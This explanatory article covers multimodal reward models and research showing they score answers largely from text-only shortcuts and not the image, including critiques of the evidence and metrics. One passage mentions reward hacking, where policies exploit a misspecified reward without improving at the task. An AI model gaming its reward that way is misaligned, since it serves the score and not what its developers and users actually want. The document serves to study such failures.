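# How small changes in wording break multimodal reward models, and how to test whether they use the image

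## What a multimodal reward model does

A multimodal reward model is a neural network that takes an image, a question about the image and an answer, and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. Researchers call this second model the policy. It is usually a vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text.

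Suppose the image shows a brown horse beside a red fence, and the question is what the picture contains. One answer is "A brown horse stands beside a red fence," and another is "A brown horse stands beside a blue fence." A working reward model scores the first answer higher. It needs the image to do this reliably, because the two sentences are equally long and fluent, and about equally plausible. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported that slight edits to a pair of answers could make such a model prefer the wrong one. They attributed this to text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that predict the preferred answer in one dataset without the image.

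### Why training needs a stand-in for human preference

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its better attempts, so every attempt needs a reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) pointed out that having people supply these rewards directly would be prohibitively expensive, because a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A hand-written formula avoids that expense, but it often produces behaviour that maximises the formula without satisfying the people who wrote it. The paper instead collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a model to them, and used that model to supply the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same approach for language models, where a single reward normally covers the whole answer.

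Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, applied the method to images. They collected 10,000 human preferences for $3,000. Crowdworkers saw an image, a conversation and two responses, and picked the response with fewer hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. If the two tied, they picked the more helpful one. A single reward model learned from both criteria, so its score combines accuracy about the image with qualities that a reader could assess from the text.

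Some tasks don't need a learned reward. A program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code, but general-purpose answers have no such check, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) notes. In *BaseReward* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference and 0 for any other. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, rose from 61.8 to 63.1, but its scores on two conversational benchmarks fell, from 82.3 to 80.3 on LLaVA-Wild and from 48.4 to 46.4 on WildVision. With a learned reward, the conversational scores rose to 84.0 and 54.0, while MathVista fell to 60.9. The exact-match rule does worse on conversation because it accepts only one answer, and there are many correct ways to describe a horse and a fence.

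### The scalar reward model

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. Developers usually make one by slightly modifying an existing vision-language model. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this conversion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. In that model, a visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of features, one for each patch. An adapter projects these features into visual tokens, which are vectors that the language model can process alongside words. The language decoder takes in the visual tokens and the text and computes an internal vector, called the hidden state, at each position. In ordinary use, a final component called the language head converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

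Wang and colleagues removed the language head and attached a fully connected layer in its place. This layer takes the hidden state that follows the answer's last token and returns a single number. In the simplest version, which Li, Wen and colleagues also used, the layer is linear:

r(image, question, answer) = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry in h, and b is a constant. Both groups froze the visual encoder and trained the adapter, the decoder and the new head. Information about the image can affect the score only if it reaches h through the decoder. The architecture doesn't force the decoder to use the visual tokens, so the model could ignore them and still produce a score.

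### The Bradley-Terry loss and pairwise accuracy

The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to the same image and question, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, converts the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is the better one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

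Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives the red-fence answer 2.0 and the blue-fence answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. Reversing the scores gives a probability of about 0.18 and a loss of about 1.70, while equal scores give 0.5 and 0.69. The slope of the loss also shrinks, from 0.82 for the reversed pair to 0.18 for the correctly ranked one, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further influence on it.

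The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability of 0.82 and loss of 0.20. Both answers in a pair share an image and a question, so the model can add the same amount to every score for one image and question, and a different amount for the next, without changing the loss. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, conclude that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. A score of 2.0 for an answer about the horse and 0.5 for an answer about a different photograph do not show that the first answer is better.

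Reward models are usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so 2.0 against 0.5 counts the same as 0.51 against 0.50. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labeled pairs across areas that include correctness, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The best models tested on it reached 72%.

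### The prompted judge

The other main design, the judge, keeps the language head. A judge is a general vision-language model that receives the image, the question, one or two answers and an instruction to evaluate them, and writes its verdict as text. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open model for this work on 113,000 examples. One example has an image of a toy train and a prompt asking for a fair comparison of two descriptions, one mentioning six cars and the other four red cars. The target output rates the second as better because the first gives the wrong number of cars. In another format, the judge receives a single answer and writes a score, such as 85, with its reasons.

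Turning written preferences into rewards takes an extra step. Xiong and colleagues compared every answer with every other answer in both orders, since a judge's preference can depend on which answer comes first, and then combined the results into one reward per answer. Eight answers require 56 ordered comparisons, and the judge must generate text for each one. A scalar model scores the same answers in eight passes without generating text. When Zhang and colleagues used a judge of this kind in reinforcement learning, they spent a substantial part of the training time waiting for its verdicts. The judge does give reasons that a person can inspect, but a reason that mentions the image does not prove that the image determined the verdict.

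Neither design is clearly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained both on the same preference data. On *VL-RewardBench* (2024), a set of deliberately difficult pairs, the scalar model ranked 75.6% of pairs correctly, against 71.4% for a judge that reasons before it answers. On Multimodal RewardBench, the judge scored 82.2% and the scalar model 64.5%, a gap that came largely from coding and safety questions. More recent results are also mixed. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and 73.2% on Multimodal RewardBench for a scalar-output model with 4 billion parameters, which scores all the candidate answers in one pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 70.5% and 82.4% on the same benchmarks.

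### What the score is for, and what a wrong ranking costs

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. Zhang et al. and Yang et al. both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

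If the reward model wrongly gives the blue-fence answer the higher score, training makes the policy more likely to produce answers of that sort, and the change to its weights can affect its answers about other images too. Over many training steps, this can lead to reward hacking, which *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as policies exploiting a misspecified reward without getting better at the task. A weaker reward model can also waste the training without causing a dramatic failure. Yang and colleagues trained the same policy with each of two reward models. Training with the one that scored all the answers together raised the policy's LLaVA-Bench score from 92.4 to 97.0, while training with a conventional one that scored each answer separately lowered it to 91.6.

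In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change, so the immediate effect of a wrong ranking is that the user gets a worse answer than one that was available. This is less serious than a damaged policy, but the method is quite sensitive to individual errors, because a single overrated answer can beat all the others. Li, Wen and colleagues tried it with 64 candidates from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, on MM-Vet, a test of recognition, text reading and knowledge. The model scored 43.4 without selection, 49.0 with a reward model trained on one preference dataset, and 39.9 with a reward model trained on another.

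The two uses overlap. Lambert describes rejection sampling, in which developers select answers with a reward model and then fine-tune the policy on them. Xiong and colleagues trained the policy on pairs of the answers their judge rated best and worst. In both methods, selection errors carry over into the policy.

Best-of-N and GRPO both compare answers to the same image and question, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt does no harm. But Zhang and colleagues obtained their best results with a mixed reward that gives 1 to an exact match and otherwise maps the reward model's score into the range from 0 to 1. The absolute level of the score matters in this scheme, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine it.

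It is also unclear how far pairwise accuracy predicts usefulness. *VL-RewardBench* found that more accurate judges were better Best-of-N selectors, but Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relation for their scalar models. One of these models scored 61.5% on that benchmark, while two others scored 66.9% and 68.2%. Yet the lower-scoring model was the one whose selections reduced the share of captions mentioning absent objects, by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's default output.

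### New data, edited answers and grounded judgement

Test data are in-distribution if they were built the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they were built differently. Li, Wen and colleagues created this contrast with three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, the AI model GPT-4V rated answers from various models. POVID contains correct answers and copies with false details inserted, while RLHF-V contains a model's answers and people's corrections of them. All three reward faithful and helpful answers to questions about images, so a model that had learned from one dataset what makes an answer good should be able to apply that to the others. For a model trained on POVID, held-out POVID pairs are an in-distribution test, and pairs from VLFeedback and RLHF-V are an out-of-distribution test.

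Changes to an answer's wording also come in two kinds. A meaning-preserving edit rewords the answer without changing its truth or quality, so the score should stay the same. A fact-changing edit makes a true statement about the image false, or a false one true, so the score should change. The fence example is a fact-changing edit. It is adapted from Li, Fan and colleagues, who produce training pairs by changing a single fact in a caption, such as the colour of a fence behind two horses, while keeping the length and style fixed.

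A grounded judgement is a score that depends on whether the answer is true of the image. Editing the answer can change whether it is true, and so can keeping the answer and replacing the photograph with one in which the fence is blue. The table gives the ranking that a grounded reward model should produce for each photograph.

| Answer | Edit | Photograph with a red fence | Photograph with a blue fence |
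|---|---|---|---|
| A brown horse stands beside a red fence. | none | higher | lower |
| Beside a red fence stands a brown horse. | meaning-preserving | higher | lower |
| A brown horse stands beside a blue fence. | fact-changing | lower | higher |

A model that scored only the text would produce the same ranking in both columns, so it would be wrong in one of them.

The size of an edit does not determine whether it changes the meaning. Replacing "red" with "blue" alters one word and reverses the truth of the answer, while the edit in the second row rearranges the whole sentence and keeps its meaning. A rewording can also keep every fact but make an answer clumsy or needlessly long. A reward model that gives such an answer a lower score is not necessarily wrong, since people care about writing quality too. A fair test of meaning-preserving edits therefore has to keep both the facts and the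 quality of the writing the same.

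## The stress test in which slightly edited answers defeated the reward model

*The Devil Is in the Details* tests edited answers on reward models trained on POVID, the dataset that pairs correct answers with copies containing false details. Li and colleagues slightly edited both answers in a pair, then scored them with a multimodal reward model and a text-only model trained on the same answers without the images. Neither model gave the chosen answer the higher score. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how POVID's rejected answers were created.

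### How GPT-4V wrote the rejected answers

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) built POVID to reduce hallucination in vision-language models. They intended it for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Earlier datasets often compared two model-written answers that could both be wrong, and Zhou and colleagues wanted one answer in each pair to be reliably right. They randomly sampled about 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of questions and answers about images, and kept the original answers as the chosen answers. GPT-4V then corrupted the originals to produce the rejected answers.

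The instructions to GPT-4V varied with the task. For captions, GPT-4V had to write a "highly confusing response" that kept the main meaning of the original but was wrong about the image. It could add an object that often appears in such scenes but was absent from this one, change the number of things or the relations between them, or alter an attribute such as colour. For short factual questions, it replaced the answer with a wrong one. For questions that needed reasoning, it rearranged the original answer into a reason followed by a result, then wrote a second version with errors in the reason. It changed the result only if the errors required it.

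One of the published caption pairs describes two men in a small boat with a television on board. In the chosen answer, one man stands while the other rows. The rejected answer describes the standing man as sitting and both men as watching the television. It also adds fishing poles, which appear in three of its five sentences. The rejected answer is 107 words long, and the chosen answer is 89.

Another pair addresses whether a person is standing next to water. The chosen answer describes a sunset with a lake and open sky, and concludes yes. The rejected answer puts the person on an ice field, adds that a few buildings seem to be visible in the distance, and concludes no. The ice field is the error that matters, and the buildings are irrelevant to the question whether or not they are in the picture.

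According to Li and colleagues, injecting false details often adds irrelevant description of this kind. If such description appears mainly in rejected answers, it becomes a marker of a bad answer. A reward model can then rank the pair correctly by scoring the answer that mentions buildings lower, without checking whether there is a lake. The marker is a text-only shortcut because it works on POVID and there is no reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

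This explanation fits some POVID pairs better than others. The prompt for the boat picture is "Describe this image", so any visible detail would be relevant, and the fishing poles are wrong only because they are not in the picture. Changing a colour or a relation also replaces words instead of adding any. Yet the text-only model ranked 398 of the 400 held-out POVID pairs (99.5%) correctly. If those pairs have the same mix of tasks as the full dataset, irrelevant description is very unlikely to be the only cue.

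Two other cues might give the rejected answers away. GPT-4V wrote all of them but only some of the chosen answers, so its phrasing may be one cue. It also had instructions to add objects that commonly appear in such scenes, so the rejected answers may describe more typical scenes than the photographs show. For example, a boat is more likely to hold fishing poles than a television. Li and colleagues did not test either cue separately.

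### The original pair and the edited pair

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues turned InternVL2-8B into a scalar reward model and trained it on 16,336 POVID pairs. They made one pass through the data in batches of 256, or about 64 weight updates. They trained the text-only model from the same starting weights on the same pairs, with the images removed. The multimodal model made no errors on the 400 held-out pairs.

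Li and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with a two-part figure. The first part is an in-distribution example from the POVID test set. They use it to argue that the models have learned to connect irrelevant description with bad answers, when they should have learned to use the image to tell right answers from wrong ones. Both approaches lead to the same choice on such a pair, so a correct ranking is not enough to tell which one a model used.

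Li and colleagues call the second part, the stress test, a simulated out-of-distribution example because they made it by editing two answers instead of taking it from another dataset. After the edits, neither the multimodal model nor the text-only model scored the chosen answer higher. Such a failure can be anything from a near tie to a large reversal.

What the test shows depends on what the edits changed. In their caption and discussion, Li and colleagues say only that the modifications were slight. They do not say whether the edits preserved each answer's meaning or changed which answer contained the irrelevant description. They still label one answer as chosen, so it presumably remained the better of the two. The edits therefore probably did not reverse which answer was true, but what else they changed is unclear.

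The water pair illustrates the difference, though it may not be one that Li and colleagues edited. If both answers are reworded but only the wrong one still mentions the buildings, a model that penalises mentioning buildings should still rank the pair correctly. If it failed, the cause would have to be some other sensitivity to wording. If the edit instead moves the mention of buildings from the wrong answer to the right one, the same penalty would lower the right answer's score and could push it below the wrong one's. If both answers mentioned the buildings, or neither did, the penalty would favour neither, and the ranking would depend on whatever else the model had learned.

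Li and colleagues' explanation therefore fits the result only if the edits removed the telltale description from the rejected answer or added it to the chosen one. They probably mean that the edits did one of these, but their description of the test does not establish it.

Moving the description would also not strictly preserve meaning, because each answer would gain or lose a statement. If the photograph showed no buildings, the edit would add a false statement to the correct answer. Even if it did show buildings, some readers would reasonably mark the answer down a little for straying from the question. But a penalty large enough to rank it below an answer that places the person beside a snowy field is much harder to defend.

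The failure of the text-only model, included for comparison, indicates that the cues it learned from POVID no longer favoured the chosen answer once the wording changed. The multimodal model failed even with the image, which suggests that the image contributed too little to outweigh the text.

A single pair is weak evidence, though. Two models guessing at random would both fail a quarter of the time, and these two were even more likely to fail together because they shared their starting weights and training answers. A model that relied on the image but could not tell ice from water in it would also get the pair wrong.

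### Whether answer length explains the shortcut

Length could be a text-only cue, since people and AI raters often prefer longer answers. Li and colleagues counted how often the chosen answer was the longer one in each training set. The table compares these shares with the accuracy of text-only models on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The middle column gives the highest accuracy a model could get on the training pairs by always picking the longer answer or always picking the shorter one.

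| Dataset | Chosen answer is longer | Best score from a fixed length preference | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 31.5% | 68.5% (prefer shorter) | 99.5% |
| VLFeedback | 59.8% | 59.8% (prefer longer) | 85.4% |
| RLHF-V | 67.8% | 67.8% (prefer longer) | 85.5% |

The gaps between the last two columns suggest that length is not the whole explanation. To test this directly, Li and colleagues removed pairs from each test set until the chosen and rejected answers were at parity in length, then measured the text-only models again. If parity means that each kind of answer is the longer one equally often, a model that always chose the longer answer, or always the shorter one, would score about 50% on these subsets. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly.

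This rules out a simple length preference as the source of the models' high accuracy. Length may still contribute, since accuracy fell slightly. Li and colleagues also balanced only the test sets, so the models had still learned from unbalanced data.

The check also doesn't identify the cues that remain. It is weak evidence against the simplest version of the irrelevant-description explanation, in which the model just penalises extra material. Added details make an answer longer, so balancing POVID for length should discard many of the pairs in which the rejected answer has the most padding. The text-only model still did well on the remaining pairs, so it must respond to something more specific than the amount of added text.

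Length could also matter more on new data than on familiar data. A model that learned from POVID to favour shorter answers would carry that preference to VLFeedback and RLHF-V, where the longer answer is usually the preferred one. The multimodal model trained on POVID did score slightly below chance on RLHF-V, at 47.8%. Li and colleagues applied the length check only to in-distribution tests, so we can't tell how much of that result comes from length rather than subtler cues.

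### How far one example goes

The observation covers only one pair of answers and two related models, which failed to prefer the chosen answer after both answers were edited. Li and colleagues conclude from this that slight changes to the text make the multimodal reward model fail, and that the failure reflects "its inability to adapt to dynamic real-world environments."

That conclusion requires more than the observation. The irrelevant description must have caused the failure, and not some other change in the wording. Similar edits must also cause failures in other pairs, and in models trained on other data. The largest leap is from edited text to dynamic environments, because the test measured robustness to different wording. The model's weights stayed fixed and nothing in the test changed over time, so the model had no opportunity to adapt.

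Li and colleagues constructed the example to expose a weakness, and they do not report how many edits they tried or how many succeeded. The example shows that such an edit can reverse the ranking, but not whether 5% or 95% of them would.

The problem is also likely to be severe in POVID, because a single AI model wrote all the rejected answers under a few fixed instructions, which is likely to leave a consistent trace in the text. VLFeedback has no injection step to leave the same marker. Its text-only accuracy of 85.4% indicates that it has shortcuts of its own, but exposing them might require different edits. The base model is another limitation. Li and colleagues repeated their cross-dataset comparisons with smaller models of 2 and 4 billion parameters, but these belong to the same InternVL family.

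The model trained on POVID still ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench, compared with 54.2% for the model trained on VLFeedback and 58.6% for the one trained on RLHF-V. Its advantage came from the hallucination and general questions, and it had almost none on reasoning. Some of the benchmark's prompts also appeared in the three training datasets. Li and colleagues removed these duplicates from the training data, but the benchmark's hallucination pairs may still resemble POVID's in style. If so, a text-only shortcut could account for part of the score.

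Using the same model to select among 64 answers raised InternVL2-8B's score on MM-Vet by 3.3 points but lowered its score on LLaVA-Bench by 3.7. A reward model can evidently fail on an edited pair and still make many useful choices, so the stress test's practical importance depends heavily on how common such failures are.

Measuring that would not be difficult. YiyangAiLab released the pairs on Hugging Face as *POVID_preference_data_for_VLLMs*, and Li and colleagues published their code. Applying one well-defined edit to all 400 held-out pairs would give a failure rate with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Editing only one answer in each pair at a time would show whether the failure comes from adding irrelevant description to the correct answer or from removing it from the wrong one.

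In their plain-language summary for the conference, Li and colleagues claim more broadly that reward models judge answers mainly by patterns in the text and ignore the visual information. The edited pair illustrates this claim, but the evidence for it has to come from their measurements over whole test sets.

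## Evidence that reward models score the text without the image

To measure how much the models rely on text across whole test sets, Li and colleagues removed the images during training, testing or both. They also tested each model on pairs from datasets it had not been trained on.

### The three datasets

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) built *VLFeedback*, the largest of the three, by collecting 82,400 instructions and giving each one to at least four models from a pool of 12. GPT-4V then rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In each pair, the answer with the higher average rating counts as better. POVID, as described above, pairs correct answers with copies into which GPT-4V inserted errors.

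Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) designed *RLHF-V* around human corrections, partly to keep out text-only shortcuts. They reasoned that a preferred answer differs from an inferior one in three ways: it does what people want, it may contain shallow patterns that merely accompany good answers, and its wording varies at random. Annotators therefore changed only the segments of an answer that were wrong about the image. The corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, so the original and corrected versions should differ in little except accuracy.

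Li and colleagues trained on 79,258 instructions from VLFeedback, 16,336 from POVID and 5,265 from a larger release of RLHF-V. For testing, they held out 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the other two datasets. No image appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Removing the image

For each dataset, Li and colleagues trained one reward model with the images and one without. They then tested both models with and without the images. The table gives the percentage pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

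| Images in training | Images at test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | none |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Removing the images from both stages lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points. On RLHF-V it fell by 1.5 points, or six of the 400 test pairs, so the correction procedure evidently did not keep text cues out of the data. One possible reason is that vision-language models make predictable mistakes. Objects account for 41% of the corrections in the original RLHF-V data, and a text-only model could learn which objects tend to be invented.

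The second row shows that the text of these datasets is enough to predict most of the labels, but it doesn't show what a model does when it also has the image. The last row is more relevant to that question because the multimodal model was trained with images and then tested without them. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average and by 4.6 points on VLFeedback, where its error rate rose from 12.9% to 17.5%. The image therefore had some effect on the scores, unless accuracy fell only because the input format was absent from training.

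Even the small loss in the last row could mean either that the model made little use of the image, or that it used both the image and the text and relied on the text when the image was removed. If the image and text support the same answer, removing one changes few rankings.

Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the second follows from the first. Classifiers given only the hypothesis do better than chance, which suggested that models trained on both parts might be ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model labelled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. The full-input models did use the context, even when the rest of the text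 contained strong cues for the original label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, but found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

The equivalent test for a reward model is to swap the photograph, as in the fence example, but Li and colleagues did not run it. Their in-distribution results show that the image is almost unnecessary on these test sets, but not that the model ignores it.

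### The same pattern in policies

A similar result had already appeared for policies trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a test of hallucination in answers about images, the policy trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues called the problem "unconditional preference" because the policy learns to prefer one answer regardless of the image.

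This experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems, because ordinary DPO, which trains with images, raised the MMHalBench score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of zero to six. Training without images therefore had only a small gain to match. The preference pairs also came from VLFeedback, so the result is not independent of Li and colleagues' finding for that dataset.

A model trained successfully without images can still use them at test time. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language policies on geometry problems with a reward for correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained without images gained 57% as much as one trained with them, and a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on blank grey images gained 78% as much. For the smaller policies, training without images raised accuracy by 13.7 points when the test included real images,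 but by only 4.4 points when it included none.

Li and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, kept nearly all their accuracy when the test images were removed. This is stronger evidence of reliance on text than the DPO result, although the models may still have used both the text and the images when both were available.

### Testing on another dataset

Li and colleagues also tested each multimodal model on all three datasets, with the images present throughout.

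| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The three in-distribution results average 91.4%, and the six out-of-distribution results average 68.1%. The lowest out-of-distribution result is the POVID model's 47.8% on RLHF-V (191 of 400 pairs). Random guessing would score that low about one time in five, so the result is best read as chance performance rather than a learned preference for wrong answers. It is still a striking failure, because both datasets contrast accurate answers with hallucinated ones.

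The losses vary widely. The model trained on VLFeedback, which contains varied answers from 12 models, did slightly better on POVID than on its own test set. The model trained on POVID, which contains injected errors, scored only 60.0% on VLFeedback. Training on varied answers seems to transfer to injected errors much better than the reverse.

VLFeedback's size could have explained its advantage, so Li and colleagues trained on random subsets of it. The model averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets when trained on 3,000 instructions, 78.4% with 5,000, and 79.3% with all 79,258. The POVID model averaged 53.9% and the RLHF-V model 71.3%.

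This control matches the datasets by number of instructions rather than number of pairs. VLFeedback has several answers per instruction, which yield nearly five pairs, so 3,000 instructions could supply about 14,500 pairs. That is still fewer than POVID's 16,336, so size can't explain POVID's poor transfer. The comparison with RLHF-V is weaker because the smallest VLFeedback subset may contain almost three times as many pairs as RLHF-V.

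Increasing model size did not remove the problem either. The 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate overall than the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions, but all three did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

A drop on new data could have many causes, including unfamiliar images and questions. To connect it to text, Li and colleagues introduced Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They start with a multimodal model and a text-only model that share their initial weights and training data. The text-only model ranks the pairs in an out-of-distribution test set, which divides the set into the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. Then:

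SFD = multimodal accuracy where the text-only model is right − multimodal accuracy where the text-only model is wrong

Suppose a test set has 400 pairs, and the text-only model ranks 240 correctly and 160 incorrectly. The multimodal model ranks 204 of the 240 correctly (85%) and 72 of the 160 (45%). Its overall accuracy is 69%, and its SFD is 40 points. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the SFD would be about zero. If the multimodal model always ranked pairs the same way as the text-only model, the SFD would be 100 points.

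Across the six out-of-distribution tests, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the multimodal models score answers mainly by text-only shortcuts. They also report that the two models' raw scores are correlated, but this is weaker evidence because, as explained earlier, training does not determine the general level of the scores for each prompt. Two models with the same starting weights could easily share those levels without ranking the answers alike.

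### Whether the two models fail together for another reason

SFD measures how much two models' errors overlap, but errors can overlap without a shared text cue. Some pairs are harder than others for any model, and some are mislabeled, so a model that judges them correctly counts as wrong.

Differences in difficulty between pairs could alone produce an SFD of 26 points. Suppose both models always rank the same 36% of pairs correctly and guess independently on the other 64%. Each model then scores 68%. The multimodal model is right on 76% of the pairs that the text-only model gets right and on 50% of the rest, a difference of 26 points. If both models have 68% accuracy and their errors are otherwise independent, this is the highest SFD that any mixture of easy and hard pairs can produce, unless the models do worse than guessing on some pairs.

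Difficulty could therefore explain the lowest SFD that Li and colleagues found, but probably not the average of 39.5. There must be pairs that both models tend to rank wrongly. Either a misleading text cue or wrong labels would produce such pairs.

Wrong labels are a concern in VLFeedback. Li, Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4V's preferences with people's on 200 pairs and found 76% agreement. Two groups of people agreed with each other just as often, so many of the disagreements may be close calls rather than errors. Labels should be more reliable in POVID and RLHF-V, where the rejected answer normally contains an error that was added deliberately or corrected in the preferred answer. Four of the six out-of-distribution tests use those two datasets, which limits how much of the results mislabelling can explain.

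The shared starting weights are harder to rule out. Ye and colleagues trained the same model on grey images in three separate runs, and each run failed between 45 and 51 pairs of visual questions that the original model had solved. The overlap between these sets of failed pairs was 0.66, where 1 means identical sets and 0.01 is expected by chance. All three runs got the same 40 individual questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. On 29 of those 39, at least one run trained with real images gave that answer too. These were policies solving problems, not reward models ranking answers, but the finding shows that related models can share very specific errors whether or not they were trained with real images.

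A better control would divide each test set several times, using a different text-only model each time. For the POVID model tested on RLHF-V, one division could use a text-only model trained on POVID and another could use one trained on VLFeedback. If the POVID model's accuracy fell equally in both cases, the likely causes would be hard pairs, bad labels or shared starting weights. A much larger fall with the POVID text-only model would point to cues learned from POVID. Li and colleagues had already trained the models this requires. Adding a text-only model from another family would test the effect of the starting weights, and having people relabel the pairs that both models missed would check for bad labels.

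### When text is legitimate evidence

Relying on text is sometimes legitimate. A reader doesn't need the image to notice that an answer contradicts itself, ignores the question, contains an arithmetic error or gives dangerous advice. Two of the three qualities that GPT-4V rated for VLFeedback, helpfulness and ethics, can be judged partly from the text. A text-only accuracy of 85.4% on that dataset therefore reflects both legitimate judgements and shortcuts.

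Judging a description by its plausibility is reasonable when the image is missing, but a reward model that has the image should check the description against it. In POVID's example, a small boat really does have a television on board, though a reader without the picture would be right to doubt it.

Some developers have deliberately trained multimodal reward models on text-only preferences. *RoVRM* (2024) added more than 340,000 text-only preference pairs to the training data for a visual reward model. While developing BaseReward, Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained some versions of a vision-language reward model entirely on text pairs. The table compares two of these with two versions trained on image-based pairs. The last column covers the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench.

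| Training data | Images in the data | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Hallucination questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Hard | no | 68.4 | 56.1 | 62.6 |
| Olmo-2 | no | 71.4 | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| MMPR | yes | 69.8 | 78.7 | 95.5 |
| RLAIF-V | yes | 65.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |

On Multimodal RewardBench, training on text alone matched or beat training on these two image-based datasets. General standards of quality learned from text evidently carry over to answers about images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this result to the safety and mathematics content of the text data. That content explains only part of the result, since the MMPR model scored 97.7% on the safety questions, higher than every text-trained model in the comparison.

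Text-trained models lose their advantage when the answer depends on the image. They scored between 58% and 63% on the hallucination questions, while the MMPR and RLAIF-V models scored above 92%. Those high scores don't prove that the image-trained models used the images, because the benchmark's hallucinated answers may share patterns of wording with their training data. But the text-trained models' low scores suggest that general standards of good writing don't reliably show whether a description is true.

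These figures need some caution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report averages over three multimodal benchmarks of 71.5 for Ultra-Hard and 64.0 for MMPR, which would clearly favor text. But a plain average of their three accuracies gives 68.9 for Ultra-Hard and 70.9 for MMPR, which puts MMPR ahead. The Ultra-Hard model's overall score on VL-RewardBench is also lower than its score in each of the benchmark's three categories, which can't happen if the overall score is an ordinary average over the questions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, found similar inconsistencies in the final BaseReward results and could not reproduce those results. The large gap on hallucination is more credible than the small differences elsewhere.

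### What the drop on new data rules out

The cross-dataset results partly answer the argument for text cues. The text-only models did nearly as well as the multimodal models on the datasets they were trained on, but poorly on the others. Coherence, relevance and sound arithmetic should count in an answer's favour in all three datasets, so if the text-only models had learned mainly such things, much of their accuracy should have carried over. A large part of what they learned must have been specific to how each dataset was made.

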